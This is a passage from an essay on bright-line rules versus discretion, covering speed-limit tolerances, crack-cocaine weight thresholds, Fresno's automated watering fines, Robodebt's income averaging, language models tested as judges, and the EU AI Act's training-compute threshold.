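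Nobody has shown how often lawmakers set limits this way. Gilbert's examples fit his theory, but he acknowledges that the scholars who first described them had other explanations. The theory fits badly where engineers set the limit near the 85th percentile of traffic speeds, which most drivers already obey. It fits better where a legislature keeps a low limit for a whole class of road. Even there, an outsider can't easily tell whether the legislature was being clever or wanted to look strict and ignored the result.

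In *A Framework for Understanding When Simple Rules Make Sense*, Wickelgren (2024) recommends setting speed limits below the best speed so that officers can choose which violations to ticket. A driver doing 40 in a 30 zone early on a clear Sunday might not be stopped, while one doing 40 there in heavy rain among pedestrians would get a ticket. The state keeps a rule whose violation is easy to prove in court, and the officer supplies the judgement about weather and traffic that the rule leaves out. Wickelgren concedes that the officer can't see why a driver is in a hurry.

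His proposal would work well if officers used the gap between the posted limit and the target speed for safety. Florida's officers did not seem to do so when they chose whom to charge in full. The gap also creates the situation Whren complained about. With a posted limit of 65 and a target of 74, an officer may lawfully stop anyone doing 70, even though they are driving as the legislature wishes.

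### Published tolerances

Police can remove some of this uncertainty by announcing a tolerance in advance. New Zealand's police used to tell drivers that they would rarely ticket anyone less than 10% over the limit, which made 110 km/h the effective limit on a 100 km/h open road. Pundit's *Dreaming of speeding with Friedrich Hayek* describes a woman who was ticketed at 115 and complained that she had been going only 5 km/h over.

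Other tolerances are part of the law. Florida's fine schedule prescribes only a warning for drivers up to 5 mph over the limit. New York State law permits a speed-camera ticket in New York City only when a car is going more than 10 mph over. Germany deducts a margin from camera readings to allow for measurement error.

Measurement error justifies only a small tolerance above the speed limit. If a device's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mph, a car doing exactly 65 in a 65 mph zone has a 16% chance of reading above 66, but only about a 0.1% chance of reading above 68. A 3 mph tolerance would protect almost every lawful driver. A 10 mph tolerance must have another purpose, such as sparing people who drifted over the limit or keeping the number of tickets acceptable.

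For a driver who only wants to avoid a fine, a published and consistently applied tolerance is a second bright line, as predictable and easy to check as the first. If New York posts a 25 mph limit on a street but issues camera tickets only for speeds above 35, drivers who know this may treat 35 as the limit everywhere.

The police can change the enforcement tolerance themselves, but not the legal limit. For one holiday weekend, New Zealand's police cut their tolerance from 10 km/h to 5, so a driver in a 100 km/h zone who could do 109 without fear of a ticket on Thursday could do only 104 on Friday. Lowering the legal limit by the same amount would have taken months of consultation and a formal rule change, while the police only had to issue a press release. *Pundit* reasonably asks whether this amounts to changing the law. Writing the tolerance into a statute, as Florida and New York have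 done, resolves that complaint.

A speeding tolerance that applies only to tickets does not answer the complaint in *Whren*. A Florida driver going 68 in a 65 zone will not be fined for speeding but has still broken the law, so an officer can pull the car over and look inside. A tolerance protects drivers from selective stops only if it applies to stops as well, or if a camera enforces the limit.

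### 280 grams

Fixing a rule can also shift discretion to a different official. In American drug law, for example, Congress has used weight thresholds to limit the sentences judges can impose. Since August 2010, a federal crack cocaine offence involving at least 280 grams has generally carried a minimum of ten years in prison. The threshold was previously 50 grams.

Drug weight is a proxy for the defendant's role, as speed is a proxy for danger on the road. A federal judge complained in *United States v. Dossie* (2012) that Congress had meant the harshest penalties for the leaders of drug businesses and the next level for managers, but had tied both to the quantity of drugs instead of the defendant's role. A low-level courier who carries enough drugs can therefore face a penalty meant for a leader.

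The drug weight used at sentencing also need not match what the police seized. Prosecutors can rely on informants' accounts of earlier sales, and in a conspiracy they can attribute the whole group's drugs to each member. If police seized nothing, the court estimates an amount. So although a judge has to apply the threshold, a prosecutor has a good deal of influence over whether a defendant falls above or below it.

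*Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (Tuttle, 2025) examined about 50,000 federal crack cases from 1999 to 2015. The share involving between 280 and 290 grams was 0.5% before the threshold moved and 3.8% afterwards. It rose by 3.4 percentage points among Black and Hispanic defendants and by 1.4 points among white defendants.

Dealers' behaviour does not seem to explain the bunching of cases at 280 grams. Tuttle found no such bunching in records of drugs that police seized, which also counts against the idea that officers timed arrests to reach the threshold. The bunching first appears in prosecutors' case files, and 20 to 30% of prosecutors account for it. Those who bunched cases at the old threshold were more likely to do so at the new one, and they kept doing it when they moved to another district.

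Tuttle finds that the extra cases at 280 grams came mostly from below that amount. The fall in cases between 50 and 280 grams is large enough to account for about 80% of the increase, though the margin of error runs from roughly half to all of it. This is evidence against a more benign explanation from the economist David Bjerk, that prosecutors and defendants bargain larger amounts down, because the extra cases would then have come from above 280 grams. Bunching was also heavier in cases that went to trial, where there was no plea bargain.

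The racial gap is harder to explain. Before 2010, weights between 60 and 280 grams were distributed almost identically for white defendants and for Black and Hispanic defendants, so the two groups seem to have been dealing in similar amounts. The gap persists among defendants with similar education, and it is larger in states where people more often searched Google for a racial slur. Tuttle treats that last result as suggestive evidence of prejudice. A 2015 working paper for the Bureau of Justice Statistics concluded that prosecutors' handling of drug weights did not affect Black and Hispanic defendants differently, but Tuttle objects that it did not account for the fact that recorded weights always cluster at round numbers.

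Tuttle's own data have weak spots. Only 544 of the defendants sentenced after 2010 were white, so the white figure depends on about nine people at 280 to 290 grams, though only six of his 500 simulations of equal treatment produced a gap as large as the real one. The prosecutors' files don't record the defendant's race, and his appendix shows that well over half of them also lack a drug weight. There is strong evidence that prosecutors cause the bunching, but much less direct evidence of why they treat defendants differently.

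Tuttle and Bjerk also disagree about how much crossing the threshold lengthens a defendant's sentence. Bjerk (2017), in *Mandatory Minimums and the Sentencing of Federal Drug Crimes*, found that crack sentences were already so long that eligibility for a minimum made no difference on average. Tuttle gets the same result for the two years Bjerk studied, but with data up to 2015 he finds that crossing the threshold adds about two years, apparently because sentences below it had become more lenient. The 2010 reform still shortened crack sentences by 1.3 years on average, and would have shortened them further if prosecutors hadn't responded.

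A study of judges alone would miss most of this. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) criticises earlier research for comparing sentences only after adjusting for the charges and facts that prosecutors had helped to determine. Two defendants recorded as having 280 grams might receive identical sentences from a judge who treated them equally, even though one was caught with 150.

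Requiring stricter proof of drug weight seems to help. Until June 2013, a judge could find the weight on a balance of probabilities. The Supreme Court then ruled in *Alleyne v. United States* that prosecutors must prove to a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact that triggers a mandatory minimum. The share of case files at 280 to 290 grams fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016. Tuttle's estimate of a sudden drop at the date of the ruling is imprecise, particularly when he uses only the surrounding weeks. *The Power of Minimum Sentencing*, a draft paper by Cooper, also suggests that stricter proof helps. It finds that a 2018 reform narrowed racial disparities only in regions where the law made drug weights hard to manipulate.

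Instructions to prosecutors have a poorer record. In August 2013 the attorney general told prosecutors not to charge the drug quantities that trigger mandatory minimum sentences against certain non-violent defendants with little criminal history. The American Judges Association's *(How Much) Do Mandatory Minimums Matter* (2020) reports a study that found no evidence that the instruction changed racial disparity in sentencing.

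### Fresno's water meters

A city that can detect every violation at almost no cost may still enforce its rules selectively. Fresno, California, restricted when residents could water their lawns, and by 2013 it had meters that recorded water use continuously, but it still relied on inspectors driving around looking for sprinklers. In the summer of 2016, about 68% of households seem to have broken the restrictions at least once, and the city penalised 0.4% of violations.

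*Man versus Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened when the city used water meters to enforce its outdoor watering rules. Between July and September 2018, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 100,000 households to either automated enforcement or the usual inspectors, and varied the size of the fines. A meter can't detect a sprinkler, so the automated system presumed that a household was watering outdoors if its use exceeded a set threshold, which the researchers also varied. The full study appeared in a journal in 2025.

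| Outcome | Effect of automated enforcement |
|---|---|
| Households fined | from 0.1% to 14.3% |
| Violations | down 17% |
| Summer water use | down about 3% |
| Households phoning the utility | up 654% |
| Complaints and disputes | up 1,102% |

Residents understood the new system and used less water, even after the experiment ended. Lower fines made no difference to violations or complaints, so residents were apparently reacting more to being caught than to the amount they owed. The city then suspended the fines, weakened the watering rules and finally adopted new rules that all but prohibited automated enforcement.

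Complaints grew about twelvefold while the share of households fined grew more than a hundredfold, so there were probably fewer complaints per fined household than before. The automated system may have annoyed each offender no more than an inspector would have, but it fined far more of them, and they were voters. Wealthy households and heavy water users complained more than others, although automated enforcement cut water use by about the same percentage at every income level.

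Van Doren, writing about this experiment, suggests that strict laws with little enforcement might be called "optimal hypocrisy", since the law itself satisfies the activists who demanded it. Fresno is good evidence for part of this idea. Residents tolerated strict watering rules while the city rarely enforced them, but the rules did not last through a summer of enforcement against everyone, which suggests that lenience had helped keep them in place.

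Strict rules don't always need lenient officials. New York kept adding speed cameras for almost a decade despite all the tickets they issued. The cameras' 10 mph tolerance may be part of the reason, because it spares the many drivers who go slightly too fast and treats them all alike. Fresno had also built some leniency into its schedule of fines, but that wasn't enough. The difference could also be that speeding kills people, unlike running sprinklers for an hour on the wrong day.

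Lenience also does harm that a city's complaint line will not record. When officials enforce a strict rule against very few people, the majority can support it without expecting to be penalised, and the few who are penalised are too scattered to get it changed. Those few are merely unlucky if officials choose them at random, but if officials choose as some of Florida's officers or some federal prosecutors did, a rule can stay popular because its burden falls mostly on other people. Full enforcement makes a majority decide whether it wants the rule as written. Fresno's residents legitimately decided that they didn't, but the city then went back to inspectors who had been penalising about one violation in 250.

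## Rules applied by software and language models

Fresno's water meters could enforce the watering rules only after somebody had turned those rules into a program. Programmers can interpret even a simple numerical rule differently. For the 2013 paper *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti had programmers write code to enforce a speed limit, and the programs produced very different numbers of tickets for the same driver.

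### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

The researchers recorded a Toyota Prius's speed from its on-board computer during a commute of about an hour. They gave the recording and the speed limit data to 52 programmers, who each worked alone to write a program that would find violations and issue mock tickets. Ars Technica's *If you hate red-light cameras, you'll really hate speeding ticket robots* (2013) reports that the programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks.

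Fifty-two programmers worked separately on programs to issue speeding tickets from sensor readings of a 66-minute drive. The driver had rarely exceeded the 55 mph limit, and never by more than 10 mph. One group of programmers was told to implement the letter of the law, another was told to implement its intent, and a third worked from a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) reports that the letter group issued 498 tickets and the intent group issued one, though each figure presumably summarises several programs. The 52 programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog.

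An example shows how reasonable people could get such different totals. Suppose a sensor records a car's speed every second in a 55 mph zone. The car travels at 57 mph for 40 seconds, drops below the limit for two seconds, and then travels at 58 mph for 30 seconds. Ten minutes later, it travels at 63 mph for a minute.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 55 | 130 |
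| Every unbroken stretch above 55 | 3 |
| The same, but joining stretches less than 10 seconds apart | 2 |
| Only stretches more than 5 mph over | 1 |
| Only stretches more than 10 mph over | 0 |

A sensor that took ten readings a second would raise the first total to 1,300 and leave the others alone.

Legislators never had to choose between these counts, because a trooper takes one reading and stops the car, which ends the offence. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues later wrote in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in an hour on a commuting route where at most two police cars were stationed on any day. Continuous tracking also raises the question of whether a longer violation is worse. The Prius exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set at the limit, so a program with no tolerance would penalise a driver who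 was trying to obey.

The contrast between 498 tickets and one makes the law look less clear than it was. The researchers had told one group to be literal and invited the other to be lenient, so much of the gap comes from the instructions. The speed limit itself was clear, but the programmers disagreed about which violations to pursue and how to count them. In ordinary enforcement, commanders, officers and prosecutors make those decisions. A fixed camera leaves fewer of them open because it measures each passing car once, and a statute can set how far over the limit a driver must be to get a ticket, as New York's does.

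When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, almost all said no. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) mentions one who said yes, if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

The researchers recommended careful specifications, testing, open code and a body to set standards. Others recommend putting a lawyer on the programming team, and Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested that advice in *Code-ifying the Law*. They asked fifteen teams to turn an excerpt from US bankruptcy law into a tool that uses laypeople's answers about their circumstances to show how the law applies to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student.

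Even the mixed teams mostly built tools that gave wrong advice and made the law seem stricter than it is, and the participants didn't notice. Professionals with more time would probably do better, but Escher and colleagues point out that much real legal software also comes from people with short deadlines and no training in each other's field. They mention a benefits system in Colorado that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appears nowhere in the law.

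Competent people can also disagree about a text that is almost pure arithmetic. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applies competing readings of Italy's electoral law to the votes cast in 2022 and finds that the choice of reading changes which deputies are elected. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites research that searched for and found cases where language models' coded versions of European Union provisions also give different results.

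The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wants governments to publish an official version of each law in computer code, so that agencies and companies don't each have to interpret the text themselves. Someone would still have to choose an interpretation, but legislators and courts could see which one was chosen.

### Robodebt

The West Point students compared the car's speed with the speed limit that lawmakers had set. In Australia, officials replaced the legal test with a different one.

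Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Whether someone had been overpaid depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, found in July 2023 that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". The software divided a person's annual income evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported.

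Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 in that fortnight. A student earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and claims nothing. In the second half she studies, earns nothing, reports this truthfully and receives $600 for each of 13 fortnights.

1. Her income for the year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000.
2. The software divides this by 26 and treats her as having earned $1,000 every fortnight.
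3. At that income, her benefit would have been $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $175.
4. The apparent overpayment is $425 a fortnight, so the software raises a debt of 13 × $425 = $5,525.

She owes nothing. Averaging can also miss a real debt. Someone who was on the benefit all year and hid earnings of $300 in half the fortnights would owe 13 × $75 = $975. But her average would be exactly $150 a fortnight, so the software would find no overpayment.

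Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a professor who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explains in Austaxpolicy that it was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. ANU Reporter quotes him as saying that Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. So the people averaging misjudged were often doing what the government had encouraged.

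The $150 in the example is an ordinary legal threshold. It may be too high or too low, but a legislature chose it as the amount people may earn before losing benefits. The average, however, was a proxy for a fact that the law required officials to establish, and no legislature had approved using it instead. The usual defence of crude rules, that some unfair results are worth accepting for the sake of clarity, can't excuse the student's debt because, unlike the safe speeder, she hadn't broken the law.

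Fresno's automated fines were somewhere in between, since the program inferred a sprinkler from a household's total water use.

A rough proxy can still be a useful reason to ask questions. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, reports that officials rarely used averaging before Robodebt, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt the average could be the only evidence of a debt, so recipients in effect had to prove that they owed nothing. Someone who received a notice in 2016 about the 2010–11 year might have needed payslips from a casual job five years earlier.

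Officials also charged penalties. Self-Employed Australia quotes the Commission's criticism of internal legal advice that seemed to treat a debt from averaging as proof that the recipient had failed to report a change in income. The Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption".

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The software applied the same formula to everyone, so a check for consistency would have found nothing wrong, and finding the fault required comparing the formula with the statute. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about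 whether the formula complied with the statute.

### Language models as judges

Robodebt's software could process only a few numbers. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can read the statute, the evidence and both sides' arguments, then write a decision with reasons. Judges have begun to use such models. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which law professor Eric Posner cited surveys suggesting that most US federal judges use AI tools in some capacity. He also described an American Arbitration Association platform that uses AI to resolve disputes privately.

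In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, on a war-crimes appeal that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had previously given to 31 federal judges. The appeal closely followed a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding an army that attacked civilians, and he argued that the prosecution had to prove he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

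Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges received a precedent that required such proof and so favoured reversing the conviction, while the other half received one that did not require it. Some judges read about a Croat defendant who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, and others read about a Serb who had ridiculed the tribunal. The defendant's attitude was legally irrelevant.

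The judges gave little weight to the precedent and were more likely to rule for the sympathetic defendant. Law students who did the same exercise followed the precedent more closely and were less swayed by sympathy. GPT-4o decided like the students, and Posner and Saran couldn't make it decide more like the judges by changing its instructions. The 2026 journal version of *Judge AI* reports that tests of numerous other models largely confirmed the result.

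Critics objected that few judges see a war-crimes appeal. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) therefore used a more ordinary case, which Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. In the case, Gary Rodgers is driving his friend Beatrice Parker when they crash, and she is badly hurt. The court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap, so the amount she can recover depends on which state's law applies.

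Some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, which has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others had to imagine sitting in South Dakota, which has a standard calling for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann chose the legal materials so that this would be the state where both people lived. If the crash happened in Kansas and both people live in Nebraska, the correct answer is Kansas law in Wyoming and Nebraska law in South Dakota, and Parker's award differs by $500,000 between the two.

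GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gave the correct answer every time. The judges, who had 50 minutes, gave it 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing between the two possible answers. Because the sample is small, the true rate for federal judges could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 65%, but even 65% would be a poor score on a question with a settled answer.

Posner and Saran, like Klerman and Spamann, count every departure from the designated law as an error. That is hard to dispute in Wyoming, where the rule depends only on where the accident happened. But a South Dakota judge who gives more weight to the place of the accident may be using the discretion that a standard allows, and Posner and Saran acknowledge that such a departure need not be lawless. The judges followed the designated law slightly more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference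 was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would be difficult to interpret, because the two states' laws differ in which facts matter as well as in how precise they are.

### Is the consistent judge the better one?

Legal realists hold that judges depart from formal rules for moral and practical reasons, and that the law develops and keeps public support partly because they do. Posner and Saran take this view seriously and don't conclude that GPT-5 is a better judge than the humans. If the realists are right, a model that never departs from the rules might endanger the legal system.

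The earlier study also makes a more specific argument, which the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes with amusement: GPT decided almost exactly as the students did, and professionals are presumably better judges than students, so GPT must be a worse judge than the professionals. This doesn't necessarily follow, because students may be worse at assessing witnesses, managing a trial or recognising when a lawyer is bluffing, and the experiment tested none of those skills.

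The realist defence suits the war-crimes case better than the car accident. Judges who ignored the precedent in the war-crimes case tended to help a defendant who might seem to deserve it. The rulings in the car accident case looked fairly random. If judges were departing from the rules to do justice to Parker or Rodgers, their decisions should have changed when the researchers made one of them a paramedic and the other a drug dealer, but sympathy for either party made no difference. Perhaps some judges thought that one state had the better law.

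GPT-5's perfect score also comes from only eight versions of one dispute. Repeating them shows that the model is consistent, but not how it would handle a new version. Other research that Posner and Saran review found that three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, often changed their answers when asked the same legal question twice, some on up to half the questions. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, matched GPT-5's perfect score on the accident case. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones that didn't work through a problem step by step before answering, and they did only slightly worse.

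Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, examined what happens when a rule conflicts with fairness. They collected about 50,000 decisions in six experiments with short hypothetical cases. The human participants were laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models were GPT-4o and two from mid-2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

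People balanced the rule against the justice of the case, but the models did not. The models largely ignored justice when Katz and Zamir instructed them to follow the law, and disregarded the law when instructed to do justice. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents changed little. Prompting the models to consider sympathy, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making one, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

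The person who writes a language model's instructions has a great deal of discretion. An official who changed one sentence in a court's prompt could shift the outcome of every close case, whereas a judge who becomes stricter affects only the cases in one courtroom. The parties might never see the changed sentence.

Katz and Zamir also found much less noise in the models' decisions than in people's. That is usually an advantage, but it makes errors harder to correct. If three appeal judges are each independently wrong in 20% of cases, a majority of them will be wrong in only 10.4%. If three copies of one model are wrong in the same 20% of cases, the panel will be unanimously wrong in all of those cases. Lawyers and legislators can also tell from disagreement between human judges that the law needs attention, and they would lose that signal if the panel were copies of one model.

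Developers have since released newer models. These should apply a clear rule at least as reliably as GPT-5 did, given how quickly the weaknesses of the 2024 models disappeared. It is less certain whether they balance law and fairness more like people do. The rigidity that Katz and Zamir measured may result from how developers trained those three models, so it may not be permanent.

### A precise instruction for every case

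Korobkin's scale distinguishes rules from standards by their predictability, so a perfectly consistent judge blurs the difference. GPT-5 always interpreted South Dakota's "most significant relationship" standard to mean the state where both people lived. If a court used GPT-5, anyone who could consult the same model beforehand could treat that standard as a rule.

The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett anticipated something similar in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), before language models could do much legal work. They argue that machines will make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. A legislature would state only a goal, and a program would use large amounts of data to turn that goal into a precise instruction for each person's circumstances, delivered in time for the person to obey. Casey and Niblett call this instruction a microdirective. In their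 analogy, a yield sign is a standard, a stop sign is a clumsy rule, and a traffic light that responds to traffic is an early microdirective.

A driver's microdirective could be a speed limit shown on the dashboard, such as 71 mph for an alert driver on a dry morning and 58 for the same driver in evening rain. People who drive safely above a fixed limit would have much less to complain about, and Montana's attorney general could have told the judges what speed was legal.

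This would give the driver better notice than a reasonable-speed law, because the dashboard adjusts for the rain before she chooses a speed. Like an electronic variable limit, it also shows her only one number.

The driver's dashboard shows only her current limit, though. She can't work out tomorrow's limit, and she doesn't know the limit for the next car. Drivers would lose the coordination that a posted limit provides, and if two cars a few metres apart had limits of 71 and 58, the difference in speed might itself be dangerous. A variable limit on an overhead sign avoids this problem, but only by giving every driver the same limit.

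A change in the speed limit also needs a grace period. Red-light cameras often have one of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. If the limit shown on the dashboard drops from 70 to 60 mph, a driver going 70 who slows by 1 mph each second will be over the limit for ten seconds. Somebody has to decide whether that is an offence, and the 52 programmers reached such different totals because they answered questions like this differently.

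A microdirective would be harder to contest than an ordinary limit. A driver with a speeding ticket can question the radar, but one given a personal limit of 58 might also want to question the limit itself, perhaps because the program wrongly classified her as tired after she had stopped twice for coffee. She would have to find out which facts the program used and what limit it would have shown without the error. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) describes a theory by the legal scholar Laurence Diver (not the Colin Diver who drafted the pilot regulations) of what makes such code legitimate. He wants its origin, purpose and operation to be visible, and his overarching requirement is that people can contest it. He also values delay because people need time to understand what the code is doing, and a driver who receives an instruction while moving has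 hardly any.

A language model could explain the 58 in fluent prose, but Posner warns that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Human judges' opinions may also conceal their motives. An appeal court can still check whether the stated reason is a good one in either case. But if a model's stated reason didn't influence its decision, refuting that reason may not change how the model decides the next case.

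Hartzog and colleagues suggest that when a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should keep people at another, for example to hear appeals. They note that this remedy is limited because people tend to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect that it has malfunctioned. The bail judges who overruled a risk score usually made the opposite mistake and trusted it too little. At the conference where the programmers' experiment first appeared, the law professor Harry Surden proposed a simpler test, that appealing an automated decision should be as easy as issuing it. Robodebt failed that test badly, since the department only had to divide annual income by 26, while the recipient had to find old payslips.

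The largest difficulty is choosing the goal. Casey and Niblett point out that a program designed only to minimise accidents would set every speed limit at zero. Lawmakers have to give the program numbers for weighing safety against travel time, fuel and pollution.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on those numbers. Suppose an hour of a driver's time is worth $20, and crashes at 65 mph cost an average of 7.7 cents a mile, rising with the fourth power of speed as in Nilsson's formula. The total cost per mile at speed *v*, in dollars, is

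20 ÷ *v* + 0.077 × (*v* ÷ 65)⁴

This is lowest at 65 mph. The best speed falls to about 57 mph if lawmakers value the harm from crashes twice as highly, and rises to about 75 mph if they value it half as highly. No amount of data about the road or the driver can show which of the three speeds is right.

Casey and Niblett accept this, and think microdirectives are better for forcing lawmakers to be explicit. They also concede that conventional laws may remain where people disagree about a law's purpose, as in criminal sentencing, where retribution and deterrence call for different sentences. This exception could cover many laws. Legislators sometimes write "reasonable" because they can't agree on anything more definite, and retribution and deterrence can conflict even over a speeding fine. In Florida, a full fine seemed to have the least effect on the drivers who were most likely to reoffend.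 A program designed only to reduce reoffending might therefore spare the worst drivers and fine the better ones, which few legislators would want to defend.

Casey and Niblett suggest that where lawmakers can't agree on a goal but are content with judges' decisions, a program could learn the pattern of past decisions and apply it consistently. They acknowledge that the program would preserve any bias most judges share, and that the law would stop developing because few new cases would reach a judge. The experiments with federal judges suggest that a program trained on the 61 decisions about the car accident would find almost no legal pattern to learn, and that one trained on the war-crimes decisions would learn to favour sympathetic defendants.

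Microdirectives would therefore weaken one old reason for choosing a standard, which is that nobody can foresee every case, but they would also require lawmakers to settle more questions of value than they do now. If lawmakers don't settle them, someone else will. Montana's speed law left patrol officers to weigh its factors, but a program would need the weights written into it. Having the legislature vote on those weights would meet the state supreme court's objection, but if a contractor's engineer chose them, one person would be making policy for every driver in the state.

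The same concern applies to a court that asks a language model what a standard requires. The boundary of the law would depend on which model the court used, and it could change when the developer released a new version. The older models that Posner and Saran tested disagreed with GPT-5 about the car accident often enough that switching models would have mattered to Parker and Rodgers.

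## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Laws in the European Union, California and New York use a bright line to single out the most powerful AI models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are mostly additions and multiplications. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

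Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, such as help someone break into a computer network. Compute is a less direct proxy for that danger than speed is for the danger of a crash, because compute is a proxy for a model's capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the appeal of using training compute as a legal threshold. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small developers. Finally, a compute threshold is a single number that lawmakers can write into a statute, unlike a general description of dangerous abilities.

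Training compute is an imperfect guide to a model's capabilities. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were better at predicting the next piece of text. Compute also partly predicts average performance across many tasks, but it doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task. This is a weakness of compute thresholds if the danger comes from one skill, such as finding flaws in software. Erben and colleagues also concede that the link between capability and risk is poorly understood.

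### Counting the operations

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly

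6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU threshold. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the short formula loses little.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of the top speed they achieve. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they averaged 40% of that, they would have passed 10²⁵ operations after about 18 days and finished training in about 67. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, reaching the threshold would cost around $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford but most university laboratories could not.

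Estimates from the two methods can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use their geometric mean. If one method gave 8 × 10²⁴ and the other 1.3 × 10²⁵, the mean would be 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the 10²⁵ threshold.

Deciding which operations to count is harder than counting them. The preamble to the AI Act includes computation for activities "intended to enhance" a model's capabilities before deployment. Erben and colleagues would leave out failed experiments, since these add nothing directly to the finished model. For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, they would count only the active ones. If a developer assembles one model from ten others, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the total is 10²⁶ FLOP. They recommend using the largest single figure instead, but acknowledge that developers could exploit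 this to hide compute. The programmers who disagreed about how many speeding tickets one drive deserved also had to decide what to count.

### How the EU presumption works

The number is only one part of the EU's test. Articles 51 and 52 of the *EU AI Act* work as follows:

1. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
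2. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP.
3. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will.
4. The provider may argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk.
5. The Commission may designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

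Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) points out that providers of other general-purpose models have no comparable duty to monitor their models after release or report incidents. A single additional training operation can therefore change a provider's duties considerably, just as driving 1 mph faster can change a fine.

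The Act's standard is "high impact capabilities", and training compute above 10²⁵ creates a rebuttable presumption that a model meets it. The threshold works like the speed limits that some states treat only as presumptions. The Commission can also designate smaller models, much as California's Basic Speed Law also applies to drivers under the limit. The Act therefore allows exceptions both above and below its threshold, which few speed laws do.

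The Commission's discretion makes the Act somewhat less predictable. A developer whose model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train can't be certain that the Commission won't designate it. The Act lists criteria for designation, including the model's size, its data, its test results and how many people use it, but doesn't weight them. One criterion contains another cutoff, under which a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there.

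Developers may also find the presumption hard to rebut. Erben and colleagues think a developer knows that its model will cross the threshold once the chips have been allocated, between a few days and two weeks before training begins. At that point there is no model to test, so the developer can do little more than compare its design with existing models.

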